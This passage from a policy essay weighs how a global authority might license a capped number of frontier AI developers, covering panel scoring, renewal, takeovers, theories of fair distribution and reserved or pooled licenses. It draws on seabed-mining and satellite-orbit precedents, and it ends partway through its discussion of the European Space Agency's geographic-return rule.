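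No panel can measure safety precisely enough for a one-point difference to mean much. If an examiner had given G 63 for safety instead of 60, G would have beaten F under the original weights. Each government would therefore lobby for the weights that suited its own companies. The authority should fix the weights before anyone applies. It could then treat applicants within, say, three points of each other as tied for the last license and draw lots between them, since losing a draw is easier to accept than losing by an arbitrary margin.

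With a maximum of three licenses per country, the same applicants (A, B, C, D, E and G) would win under all the weights above. But F would lose to G despite scoring 20 points higher on safety. An authority unwilling to trade safety for access could rank applicants by safety alone and use the other scores only to break ties.

### Duration and renewal

Britain's 3G licenses ran until the end of 2021, giving the winners about two decades to recover the cost of their networks. Frontier developers recover much of a model's cost within months, so a shorter license term is less likely to discourage them, although data centers take longer to pay off.

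At renewal, license holders would have an advantage they had not earned through better safety, because they would have spent years training frontier models while rejected applicants could not. A panel should therefore give no points for capability or frontier experience, and should judge holders on how well they had obeyed their license conditions. With six-year terms and staggered expiry dates, one license would come up for renewal each year. A rejected developer could then reapply after a year, and the authority would never have to replace all the license holders at once.

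### Resale and change of control

British 3G licenses were not transferable, but investors could buy the company that held one. TIW had paid £4.4 billion for license A, and within about three months of the auction, a deal for TIW shares implied that the license was worth about £6 billion. The government had accepted the risk of a lower price to bring in a newcomer, whose owners could then profit from the discount by selling their shares.

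A ban on selling AI licenses would therefore need a rule on change of control. Anyone buying a license holder should have to meet the entry criteria before the purchase goes through. Some auction experts favor resale because the original buyer may not be the best user. Binmore and Klemperer doubt that resale reliably corrects a bad allocation. An AI authority has a stronger objection, since the highest offer might come from a developer it had just refused a license.

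Takeovers can also happen during the selection. In October 1999, the German company Mannesmann bought Orange, and Vodafone then launched a hostile takeover bid for Mannesmann. Vodafone and Orange, two of the main bidders in the British auction, were about to have the same owner. The government let both take part because Vodafone had promised to sell Orange, but barred them from sharing information or coordinating bids. France Telecom bought Orange after the auction.

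If one AI license holder bought another, the authority could cancel one of the two licenses and offer it to a new applicant. The British regulator had a similar power. But the merged company would still have both sets of model weights and both research teams, so the authority should review the purchase before it closes and keep the two companies separate in the meantime. It should also review purchases of unlicensed developers, because the four refused applicants would be cheap to buy, and buying them would remove the most likely challengers at the next renewal.

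An owner's other businesses matter too. A license for xAI would in practice go to its parent, the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, so the fitness test would have to cover SpaceX's managers. If SpaceX later sold xAI to a foreign buyer, the sponsoring state might change, and the license should then lapse unless the new state agreed to take responsibility.

A stock market listing changes ownership more gradually. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, which critics wanted Congress to delay, would not by itself put anyone new in control. But the company's shares would change hands every day, and the authority could not approve each trade. It could require approval when an investor reaches a set percentage of the votes, such as 10%, and count investors who act together as one. The license should also bar the holder from pledging its model weights as collateral, since lenders could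 otherwise claim them if the company went bankrupt.

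## Principles of fair distribution

An authority can allocate licenses through an honest auction or a careful panel and still leave most of humanity with nothing. Whether that is unfair depends on what people have a claim to. A licensing system distributes four things: permission to develop frontier AI, control over decisions such as the size of the cap, exposure to accident risk, and proceeds, meaning money and use of the models.

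### Permission, control, risk and proceeds

In the six-license case, six companies would have permission to develop frontier AI, the member states would share control, and everyone would bear the risk of a catastrophe. The license terms would determine who received the proceeds.

Six licenses are too few to divide among 8.2 billion people. A lottery open to everyone would give each person a chance of about one in 1.4 billion, and the winners could do little with a license except sell it. Proceeds can be shared with everyone in small amounts. Control can be only partly shared, because states can split votes, but a few people may have to decide within hours whether to halt a training run. The risk of a global catastrophe can hardly be divided at all. A developer can't exempt any one country from it, so the authority can only raise or lower it for everyone.

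Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a similar separation in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they treat a say in its governance and protection from its risks as further questions. One of their examples is the three-point seat belt, invented by a Volvo engineer in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free, so drivers everywhere benefited without having a role in the design or a vote at Volvo. They also argue that a benefit has to be more than an opportunity. A right to subscribe to a frontier model does little for the two billion people without internet access. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is one of the ten applicants, although the argument goes against the interests of a developer that wants to keep all its profits.

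### Equal shares

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two reasons for wanting equal shares. Some people think inequality is bad in itself, however it came about. Others think only that anyone who hands out goods should hand them out equally, unless there is a moral reason to do otherwise. On the second view, there may be nothing wrong with inequality that nobody produced.

Even the second, weaker view applies to a licensing authority. When no one needs a license, nobody distributes permission to train frontier models. Once an authority issues six licenses and forbids everyone else to compete, it has to justify the unequal shares. The license holders' skill at preventing accidents can justify the unequal permission, but it doesn't explain why they should also keep all the proceeds.

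Equality has a well-known difficulty, which Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. Suppose six licensed developers would raise half of humanity from 100 to 200 on some scale of well-being, and the other half from 100 to 101. Refusing all six licenses would leave everyone at 100. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the refusal would be better in one respect, although it helps nobody. An egalitarian can reply that equality is only one value among several, and that here the loss of well-being outweighs it. On the second view, the problem needn't arise, because one can hold that there is a reason to remove inequality only when doing so helps those who have less. (Refusing all six licenses for safety reasons would not be leveling down, since it would protect everyone from a risk.)

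Equal shares per person also differ from equal shares per state. If the United States and China divided six licenses by population, China's share would be 4.8, so it would get five and the United States one. If they divided them by state, each would get three and the other 191 UN members none. Neither result has much to do with who can develop AI safely. It makes more sense to divide votes equally among states, because they are the parties to a treaty, and proceeds equally among people, because they benefit from them.

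### Priority to the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed the difference principle, under which economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group. Derek Parfit describes a related idea, the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. It avoids the Levelling Down Objection because, on this view, making rich people poorer is not an improvement if it benefits no one else.

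The case for priority draws on the role of luck. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite figures showing that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. No child has done anything to deserve either position. Parfit cautions that the arbitrariness of people's advantages may show that they have no special claim to them without showing that anyone should redistribute them. Utilitarians agree that such advantages are arbitrary but would redistribute them only to increase the total benefit.

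The Priority View also does not specify how much extra weight the worst off should get. Suppose one set of license terms would produce 10 units of well-being in rich countries and another would produce 4 units in poor ones. The second set is better if benefits to the poor count triple (12 to 10), but worse if they count double (8 to 10). An authority would have to choose the weight openly, as it would for a scored selection.

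A licensing authority that gave priority to the worst off would have to decide what "worst off" means. Parfit imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and subsidizing seaside holidays for the poor. If priority goes to people whose lives are worse overall, the holidays come first, which seems wrong to many people. One answer is to rank needs instead of people, so that relieving severe pain comes before providing a holiday, regardless of who is in pain. An authority that did this would ask which medical or educational uses of AI were most urgent, and some of the beneficiaries would live in rich countries.

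In the six-license case, the priority principle would favor the six developers that did the most for the people with the least, including by protecting them from accidents. It would not automatically favor a company from a poorer country, because the company's profits might go to a few wealthy owners there.

### Sufficiency

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that morality requires everyone to have enough, and that beyond that it doesn't matter whether some people have more than others. This view is attractive because it focuses on hunger and disease instead of on comparisons between people who are already comfortable. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite figures showing that about one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. They reach a similar position through human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its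 benefits, but they concede that a claim based on basic needs no longer applies once those needs are met.

If AI made everyone on Earth comfortable and the owners of six companies kept everything else, nobody would have a complaint about the distribution on Frankfurt's view. A weaker sufficiency view can avoid this conclusion by replacing the claim that no principle applies above the threshold with a "shift thesis," on which the reasons for distribution change once people have enough (Timmer 2021). An authority could first use the proceeds to meet basic needs everywhere, then divide the rest by another rule, such as equal shares.

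Counting how many people reach the threshold can also lead to bad decisions. With a limited fund, the authority could raise the number fastest by helping those just below the threshold and ignoring those who are starving. To avoid this, it would have to give extra weight to the people furthest below, which brings back part of the priority principle.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the threshold may rise as technology makes better health and education possible, entitling people to more of both. If AI diagnosis became normal medical care, a clinic without it might no longer provide enough. Sufficiency is therefore little help in deciding which companies should win the six licenses, but it supports requiring every license holder to help provide a minimum level of access.

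### Whether these principles hold between states

Applying any of these three principles worldwide assumes that people in different countries owe one another a fair distribution, which Rawls did not accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) traces the modern debate to his decision to limit the difference principle to people living under the same state.

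Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge used Rawls's own reasoning to argue, against Rawls, that his difference principle should apply globally. Rawls thought that being born into a rich family is morally arbitrary, and Pogge replied that nationality is "just one further deep contingency" of the same kind. Beitz argued that the world economy is already a scheme of social cooperation, with rules that divide its gains. If they are right, a licensing treaty would have to benefit the world's worst-off people at least as much as any feasible alternative would.

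In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls rejected a global version of his difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. In his earlier theory, citizens choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. In the later book, representatives of peoples choose without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people is. They accept eight principles, including respect for treaties and human rights, equality between peoples, and a duty to help societies too burdened to maintain decent institutions. They don't ask for the difference principle, because they know their own peoples have enough to maintain such institutions. The duty to help ends once every society can maintain them. Rawls also believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, so forcing one people to compensate another would disrespect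 the choices both had made.

On Rawls's view, the United States and China might have to help a struggling state build a working government, but they would not have to share license profits with a poor country that was already well governed. His claim that wealth comes mainly from good institutions would be weaker if income came to depend on who controls the best AI models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warn that AI could reverse what developing countries have gained from the world economy over the past half century.

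Rawls is more demanding about control. He holds that peoples are equal parties to the agreements that bind them, and he objects to inequalities that stop them from negotiating as equals. If two governments wrote a treaty and 191 others had no real choice but to accept it, the treaty would therefore be unjust on his view, even if it shared the proceeds generously.

Later philosophers have defended Rawls's boundary by pointing to coercion. Michael Blake argues that a state owes its citizens a fair distribution because it forces them to obey its laws. Thomas Nagel goes further and thinks there is no justice at all beyond the state, only humanitarian duties such as preventing starvation. For Nagel, coercion creates duties of distribution only if it is carried out in the name of those it binds. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reply that the World Trade Organization also coerces people, since leaving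 it is not a realistic option for any country.

A global licensing authority would be a stronger example than the WTO. It would forbid an activity everywhere, and it might use the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose to punish states that stayed out. A follower of Nagel could answer that national governments would still do the enforcing, and that the authority would not be acting in the name of the people it restrained. But the second answer is hard to maintain if the authority claims to represent humanity. The absence of such coercion is supposed to excuse states from sharing. The treaty would create much of it, so the case for holding states to demanding principles would be stronger once the treaty took effect.

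In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) applied Rawls's theory to AI within a single society. He argued that because AI increasingly shapes how a society's main institutions work, egalitarian standards apply to it, including a requirement of public justification. That argument alone doesn't apply across borders. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) try to make a case that does, and some of their arguments don't depend on shared institutions. One is that people should do something very good for others when it costs them little. Developers could object that frontier models cost billions, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the cost should be judged relative to the good that helping would do. Philosophers who count the absolute cost will find this less persuasive.

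### Contribution

Developers can answer all these claims by pointing out that they built the models. Under the contribution principle, people who produce something together should share it according to what each put in. Parfit describes one version, common among philosophers who base justice on mutual benefit, in which the contributors get equal shares if none has a special claim.

The principle helps developers less than they might expect, because a model has many contributors. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists workers, users, content creators, public research, energy systems and natural resources in many countries, and concludes that the country hosting a leading AI firm does not have the only legitimate claim to the profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add the "global tree of knowledge," the ideas that people have built up over centuries, without which nobody could have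 made a language model.

Nozick denied that receiving a benefit from others creates an obligation they may enforce. On his view, a passer-by who enjoys the neighbors' music owes them nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that developers, unlike the passer-by, actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

A harder problem is that some people contribute nothing. Parfit notes that contribution views can leave out children, future generations and people whose disabilities prevent them from taking part. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider farmers, fishers and the inhabitants of remote islands. They argue on practical grounds that since nobody can trace every contribution, the best policy is to make sure that everyone benefits. This supports a minimum payment to all, but not equal shares. A fisher in Kiribati clearly added less to a model than the chipmaker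 TSMC did, even if nobody can measure the fisher's contribution. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some people may deserve more than others, and reject only an exclusive right to the benefits.

Contribution to AI development is a poor basis for granting licenses. A developer that invented many of the field's methods might still be careless with its latest model, and past research can be rewarded with money instead. The same reasoning applies to claims based on having entered the field first. In the six-license case, the contribution principle would direct some of the proceeds to places such as Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia, which have no applicant but supply chips or host data centers.

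### Consent of those put at risk

People who contribute nothing to frontier AI can still die in an accident it causes. Social contract theorists such as Locke held that nobody may exercise political power over free people without their consent, and a similar principle would forbid developers to impose serious risks on people who haven't agreed to them. If each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophic accident each year, the illustrative figure used earlier, the chance of at least one such accident is about 5.9% a year. Shareholders accept that risk in return for profit, but nobody has asked most of the other people who bear it.

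Taken literally, a principle that requires everyone's consent would stop all frontier development. If only one person in a million refused, about 8,200 people could each block every license. They could also block air travel and most new medicines, and a veto that prevented a cure would itself harm people.

There are two ways to weaken the requirement. Governments could consent for their citizens, although an authoritarian government's signature is poor evidence of what its people would accept. Or the authority could ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the terms, a test associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A person who gained nothing from AI and faced the same danger as a shareholder would have good grounds to reject them. Someone with access to better medicine, a vote through her government and a share of the proceeds would have weaker grounds. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention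 that imposing risk on people may be a reason to compensate them, but they don't develop the idea.

Of the six principles, consent is the most relevant to control. It would give states without a developer a vote on the cap and the safety standard, because those decisions determine how much risk their citizens face. Consent provides no basis for choosing between ten equally safe applicants, but it could justify issuing four licenses instead of six if enough states refused the extra risk.

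### Common heritage of mankind

The idea that humanity owns some things in common is older than the phrase "common heritage of mankind", which is best known from the law of the deep seabed. In 1797, Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. The philosophers Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne have defended versions of a global resource trust, which would pay everyone when someone uses up shared resources. René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration, extended the idea to science.

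A model's weights are less like land, because companies made them. The right to train a frontier model while others may not is a better candidate for common ownership. States, rather than developers, create a license's scarcity value by agreeing to a cap, so they can fairly claim that value for the people they represent. At the $1 billion a year in extra profit per license from the earlier example, six licenses would yield $6 billion a year, or about 73 cents per person, so sharing this money would not by itself make anyone much richer.

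Common ownership of frontier AI doesn't have to give everyone a right to a copy of the weights, which some people would use to attack a power grid. An authority could hold the licenses in trust, lease them to qualified developers and distribute the fees. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly accept limits on sharing dangerous knowledge, provided that people receive the benefit in another form, such as a service. Under this arrangement, the six winners would hold leases that expire, which fits the fixed terms that a cap already requires.

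### India and Barbados in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's plan for an international AI project, published by Forethought, reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, which are those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack the project's members. It divides half of this equity equally among those countries and the other half in proportion to their populations.

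If all 193 UN members qualified, each would get 5% ÷ 193, or about 0.026%, from the first half. India, with about 1.46 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, would get another 0.89% from the second half, for a total of 0.92%. Barbados has about 282,000 people, so the second half would add less than 0.0002% and its total would stay at about 0.026%. India would get 35 times as much as Barbados in total, but Barbados would get roughly 150 times as much per person. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, that would be about $925 per Barbadian and $6.27 per Indian.

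| Principle | Does it allow the split? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares by person | No | An Indian receives less than 1% of a Barbadian's share |
| Equal shares by state | Only the half divided by country | India receives 35 times as much as Barbados |
| Priority to the worst off | No | Barbadians are richer than Indians on average |
| Sufficiency | Not while many Indians lack essentials | The money could meet more basic needs in India |
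| Contribution | Probably not | Nothing suggests that a Barbadian contributes 150 times as much |
| Consent | Yes, if both governments freely agree | But compensation for risk would be about equal per person |
| Common heritage | Depends on the owner | Individuals would have equal claims, while states could agree on other shares |

Rawls's *Law of Peoples* would also allow the split, since it sets no rule for dividing wealth between well-ordered peoples.

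Dividing half the reserve equally among states helps small states cover basic costs, but covering those costs doesn't take half the reserve. Under a pure population rule, everyone would get $12.20 and Barbados would receive only about $3.4 million a year, which might not pay for a competent AI regulator. If each state received a fixed $20 million, the total would be $3.9 billion, and the remaining $96.1 billion would still provide $11.70 per person. A Barbadian would then get about seven times as much as an Indian instead of 150 times.

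Someone who gave absolute priority to the poorest would reject all of these formulas. Paying the whole $100 billion to the poorest tenth of humanity would give each person about $122 a year. That would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by 11%.

One problem is that equity in MacAskill's plan carries votes as well as profits, so a single formula has to allocate both. A country also needs more than 1% of the investment to get a board seat, and India's reserved share would fall short of that even if it counted as investment. Separating votes from profits would let the project divide profits mostly by population and give small states a larger say in its decisions. MacAskill calls the narrow group of founding members "unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it on grounds of feasibility.

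### Safety as a limit on fairness or as part of it

A developer from a poor country might fail the security test. If safety is a limit on fairness, the developer still has a fair claim to a license, but the authority overrides it to protect everyone and might owe the country something in return. If safety is part of fairness, the developer never had such a claim, because nobody is entitled to put others in serious danger.

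The second view fits permission better. Suppose the authority gave the sixth license to a developer with a 2% yearly risk of a catastrophic accident instead of 1%, in order to include a poorer country. If the risks are independent, the total risk would rise from 5.9% to 6.8% a year. If a catastrophe killed 1% of humanity, or 82 million people, the change would cause an average of 780,000 additional deaths a year. Because most people live outside the rich countries, most of these deaths would be among the people the allocation was meant to help.

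This reasoning covers only precautions that reduce danger. A rule that applicants must own their data centers, for example, would exclude poorer applicants without making anyone safer if rented ones could be equally secure. When a country is refused a license for a good reason, its citizens still bear the risk from the six developers that received licenses, so they keep their claim to a share of the proceeds and a say in the safety standard.

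It is less clear how the authority should treat differences in safety above the passing mark. In the invented scores for the panel, applicant F scored 20 points higher than G on safety, while G offered other countries much better access to its models. If both have reduced the danger to a level that the people exposed to it could reasonably accept, the authority can fairly prefer G. If the 20 points still represent a serious difference in the chance of a catastrophe, the passing mark is too low, and the authority should raise it before comparing them on access.

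## Licenses reserved for states that have no frontier developer

A state with no frontier developer has no company that can use a frontier license today, but it could still benefit from having one. It could hold the license until one of its companies qualified, lease it to a foreign developer, or use it to claim a seat where governments make decisions about frontier AI.

Leasing would probably earn a state the most. With the earlier figures of $1 billion a year in extra profit and a 10% discount rate, a state that leased its license for five years and took half the profit would receive $1.9 billion in present value. A state that waited ten years for its own developer, then kept all the profit for five years, would receive $1.5 billion, but only if the developer appeared. If the chance of that were one in ten, waiting would be worth about $146 million.

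Governments also want a say in AI governance. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. But a treaty can give states votes without giving them licenses, and license holders should have no vote on the cap. For a state that can't use it, a reserved license is therefore mainly a commercial asset. Governments have previously reserved rights for latecomers in the deep seabed and in satellite orbits.

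### Two seabed areas of equal value

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) decides who may explore or mine it. Most interest is in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

ISA's *Current status of the reserved areas with the International Seabed Authority* (2024) explains how developing states get access to seabed mining sites. A developed state that wants to explore for nodules must propose an area of up to 150,000 square kilometers that is large and rich enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its survey data. An expert commission checks the estimate and recommends which part the applicant should get. The other part goes into a "site bank" open only to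 developing states and the Enterprise, ISA's mining organization.

The rule works like dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. An applicant that doesn't know which part it will get has a reason to make the parts equal. Developing states also get some survey data from the bank for free, although the data are patchy, with samples up to 100 kilometers apart in some blocks.

For sulphide deposits and cobalt-rich crusts, the ISA lets applicants offer the Enterprise a share in a future joint venture instead of an area. Every applicant for sulphides has chosen the joint venture, as have three of the four applicants for crusts. An AI authority that let developers choose between giving something up now and promising a share later should expect most of them to promise a share.

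By 2024, applicants had contributed 1.39 million square kilometers of nodule areas. Contractors from seven states (Tonga, Nauru, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica) had taken up 36% of this area, and none had gone to the Enterprise. The ISA gives two figures for the area still unclaimed, equal to 60% and 69% of the total.

Two Chinese organizations contributed areas to the bank, and a third, China Minmetals, in 2017 took out an area made up partly of blocks that one of the first two had contributed. If an AI authority used the same definition of "developing states" to reserve a license, China could claim it. Eligibility should instead depend on whether a state has a frontier developer.

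### Nauru and the 2011 advisory opinion

In 2008, Nauru (renamed Naoero in July 2026), a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) to explore a reserved area. Nauru later told ISA that it lacked the money and technology for seabed mining and had to work with private companies. NORI is a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company (TMC). Mongabay's *Canadian miner looms large as Nauru expedites key deep sea mining rules* (2021) reported that TMC also owned the companies that Tonga and Kiribati sponsored. The three contracts cover 45% of the reserved area that developing states have taken up.

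Nauru argued that liability for serious damage caused by NORI could leave the state "losing more than it actually has." At Nauru's suggestion, ISA asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what legal responsibilities a sponsoring state has. The tribunal's seabed chamber answered in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

According to the opinion, the convention binds only states, so sponsorship is the legal link that makes a company follow it. A contractor needs the sponsorship of the state whose nationality it holds. If another state or its nationals effectively control the contractor, that state must sponsor it too. No state has to sponsor a contractor, but a state that does must ensure that the contractor complies. A sponsor that has passed suitable laws and taken reasonable steps to enforce them is not liable for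 damage that the contractor causes by breaking the rules.

As *Deep seabed mining* points out, this standard of diligence is the same for rich and poor sponsors. The chamber feared that companies would otherwise register wherever duties were lightest, creating sponsoring states "of convenience."

The rule helped Nauru, because a small state can pass a law even if it can't pay for a disaster. NORI received a 15-year contract in July 2011, five months after the opinion. But if the sponsor was diligent and the contractor goes bankrupt, the rule can leave victims without compensation. This gap would be much larger for frontier AI.

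Equal duties also don't give states equal means to carry them out. Nauru now has a seabed regulator and, since June 2025, detailed sponsorship regulations that include an annual compliance statement. An AI authority would have to check whether a regulator in a state like Nauru could understand and stop a training run, as in the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues.

### When the contractor turns to another regulator

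In June 2021, Nauru notified the ISA that NORI intended to apply within two years for permission to mine, according to Loop Nauru. The ISA had been drafting mining rules since 2014. *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (Koch, 2026) reports that the rules were still unfinished after the ISA's March 2026 meeting, which approved no mining.

By then TMC was pursuing another route through the United States, which has not joined the convention. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up US permits for seabed mining. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) says TMC's American subsidiary applied to mine 65,000 square kilometers of the Pacific, including parts of the areas that ISA had assigned to NORI and its Tongan sister company. In May 2026, the US regulator found that the application met its requirements. The company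 expects the process to finish by early 2027.

Nauru had already promised not to oppose or obstruct TMC's American application, or any mining under an American permit, except to defend its own rights or reputation. ISA's *Statement of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) quotes this clause from the sponsorship agreement that Nauru and NORI updated in June 2025. Under the convention, a sponsor must help ISA control its contractor, and it is hard to see how Nauru could fully meet both obligations.

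In March 2026, ISA asked the two contractors whether they had done anything that might help someone appropriate the seabed outside the convention. They objected to the procedure and took ISA to the tribunal. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber delivers its Order in case concerning an inquiry* (2026) records that on July 18 the chamber told ISA to follow due process and explain its questions. The chamber did not grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry, and it has not yet ruled on the merits. Two days after the order, ISA's council extended NORI's contract by five years, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026).

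ISA has not found that either contractor broke its contract, and Nauru's government says it wants rules that are fair to small island states. TMC (2026) says the two contractors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, which Nauru could not have raised alone. Still, a sponsor that depends on one company for the whole project cannot easily discipline that company. The dispute also suggests that a reserved right loses much of its value if a major power stays outside the system and offers the same resource on its own terms.

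### Satellite orbits

A satellite about 36,000 kilometers above the equator goes around the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot. Satellites in this geostationary orbit can interfere with each other if they are close together and use the same frequencies, so good positions are scarce. Under the usual procedure of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a state files for a position and then negotiates with states whose satellites its own might disturb. Earlier filings have priority, which favored the few states that already had satellites.

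In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and other equatorial states claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Other states rejected the claim because the Outer Space Treaty forbids national appropriation of space. But many developing countries also worried that no positions would be left by the time they could use one. In 1988, an ITU conference adopted a plan that gives every member state at least one position, with a fixed set of frequencies.

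A state keeps its allotment under the plan whether or not it has a satellite. Many allotments have stayed unused, partly because each is designed to serve only the state's own territory, and a small country rarely has enough customers to pay for a satellite.

Tonga made money from the first-come procedure instead. Around 1990, this kingdom of about 100,000 people filed for 16 orbital positions, far more than it needed. The satellite consortium Intelsat objected, and Tonga settled for six. It leased positions to foreign operators through Tongasat, a company in which the king's daughter held a majority stake. Tonga broke no rule, and larger states had also filed for positions they might not use. But the lease income went through a private company, so holding the positions did not automatically benefit Tongans in general.

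### Idle rights and sponsorship of convenience

Both systems had trouble with idle rights, which go unused but still keep others out, and with sponsorship of convenience, in which a state provides only its formal sponsorship and a foreign company supplies everything else. Regulators have tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Where regulators tried it | Weakness there | Problem for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
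| Deadline for use | Orbital filings lapse after seven years without a satellite | An operator can park an old satellite in the position for 90 days | It rewards starting a training run |
| Fixed term | Seabed exploration contracts last 15 years | Eight nodule contractors had applied for extensions by January 2026 | It works only if renewal is uncertain |
| Partial return | A Russian ministry has given back a third of its area for cobalt-rich crusts | The holder keeps the rest | Nobody can return a third of a license |
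| Naming poor performers | ISA named the holders of four contracts in 2025, two of them in reserved areas | Naming carries no penalty in itself | A state with no developer has no performance to judge |
| Test of effective control | The convention requires a controlling state to act as a second sponsor | ISA lists Nauru as NORI's only sponsor, despite its Canadian parent | Control may lie in staff, chips or model weights |

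A reserved license can go unused or come under foreign control, and the remedies for one problem tend to make the other worse. A deadline for using the license pushes a state with no AI industry toward a foreign partner, because the state can't build an industry in time. A strict test of control excludes that partner, and the license then goes unused. Nauru could explore its seabed area only with outside money, and most states would also need outside money to use a frontier license.

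For AI, sponsorship of convenience is more dangerous than leaving a license unused. An unused frontier license harms nobody directly and may prevent an accident, whereas an unused seabed area leaves metal in the ground and an unused orbital position wastes part of a scarce resource. An authority should therefore apply the control test strictly and set no deadline for using a license.

### Reserving one of the six licenses

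The best argument for a reserved license is that a cap could make today's distribution of developers permanent. The compute forecast for 2031 suggests that several states outside the United States, China and Europe may soon host very large data centers. If one of them produced a safe developer, all six licenses would already be taken. A developer in a third country would also give another government the expertise to check American and Chinese claims. And states are more likely to enforce a treaty, for example by refusing to trade with violators, if they might receive a license under it.

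The first obstacle is cost. At an assumed $30,000 each, Anthropic's 1.2 million H100-equivalents would cost $36 billion, before any spending on buildings, power or staff. Few states without a frontier developer could pay that. The most likely candidates are Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so a license reserved for the sake of fairness might go to some of the richest countries in the world. These states would also need American permission to import the chips, which would give the US government a veto over a license meant to be independent of it.

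A reserved license doesn't have to add risk if it is one of the six licenses and its holder meets the same entry criteria as other license holders. Issuing it as a seventh would raise the illustrative yearly risk of a catastrophic accident from 5.9% to 6.8%. Either way, the sponsoring state would be supervising a frontier developer for the first time.

A foreign firm could also capture the reserved license. If ten developers qualify for six licenses and the authority reserves one, five developers miss out. Each of them would have a strong reason to set up a subsidiary in an eligible state and offer its government a share of the profit. The state would get money, and the developer would get a license and a less experienced regulator.

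Counting a subsidiary as part of its parent would stop this, but a foreign developer could avoid that rule by controlling a local firm without owning shares in it. It could rent the firm chips, lend it engineers and keep the only full copy of the weights. The authority should treat the foreign developer as controlling the project if only that developer could continue it after the partnership ended.

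The Nauru dispute suggests two further conditions. The sponsoring state should publish its agreement with the developer, and the authority should reject any clause that limits the state's freedom to act against the developer. The license should also end if the holder or its parent applies to train a frontier model under a government outside the treaty, although the holder would keep what it had learned. ISA had a similar concern when it asked whether NORI had shared exploration data outside its contract.

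### Whether an idle license counts toward the cap

If an idle license counts, only five developers are active, and the illustrative yearly risk falls from 5.9% to 4.9%. Some governments might want a license for this reason. But if five developers are safer than six, the states should lower the cap openly. The five active developers would also profit from one fewer competitor, and could quietly pay the state to keep its license unused.

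If an idle license doesn't count toward the cap, the authority can let a sixth developer operate in the meantime. When the state is ready to use its license, the authority must either allow a seventh developer, which breaks the cap, or shut one down.

Licenses could have staggered six-year terms, with one up for renewal each year. An eligible state could then have a right to the next license that expires, rather than holding an unused one, provided that its developer meets the entry criteria and no other state is already using the reservation. It would wait at most a year, which is short compared with the time it takes to build a frontier developer. Six developers could be active throughout, and no state would have an idle license to lease or to keep empty for a fee.

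The United States and China would have to agree in advance which of them would give up a place, though neither would want to. They could alternate, or choose based on when their licenses expire. The right would also be worth little to a country such as Nauru, which has no realistic prospect of having a frontier developer. Such countries would benefit more from a share in a jointly held license, or from money and access to models.

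## Licenses held jointly by groups of states

A pooled license is one that several states hold through a common organization. It would suit countries that can't afford a frontier developer alone, and as a group they could get better terms from a foreign company than a small state such as Nauru could alone. The members would have to agree on who may join, how to weight votes, where the work takes place, and who may use the finished model. These questions are linked because a state that pays a tenth of the cost will expect about a tenth of the votes, the jobs or the computing time, and may trade one for another.

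Governments have shared expensive and sensitive technology before, mainly in space and in uranium enrichment.

### Geographic return at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) has the most exact rule for dividing work among member states. Under its principle of geographic return, each state's companies receive contracts in proportion to what the state pays in. ESA measures this with a return coefficient, which is a state's share of the value of all contracts divided by its share of all contributions. The ideal coefficient is 1, and a state that pays 10% of the budget and whose companies win 8% of the work has a coefficient of 0.8.

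ESA weights each contract by its technological interest, so routine work counts for less toward a state's coefficient. It calculates the coefficient for each program as well as overall, and sets a minimum for each category of program. Since 1997, the main rule has been that every state must reach a minimum overall coefficient by the end of a set period. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives 0.98 as an example. If a state is behind, the agency must direct later contracts to that state's companies.

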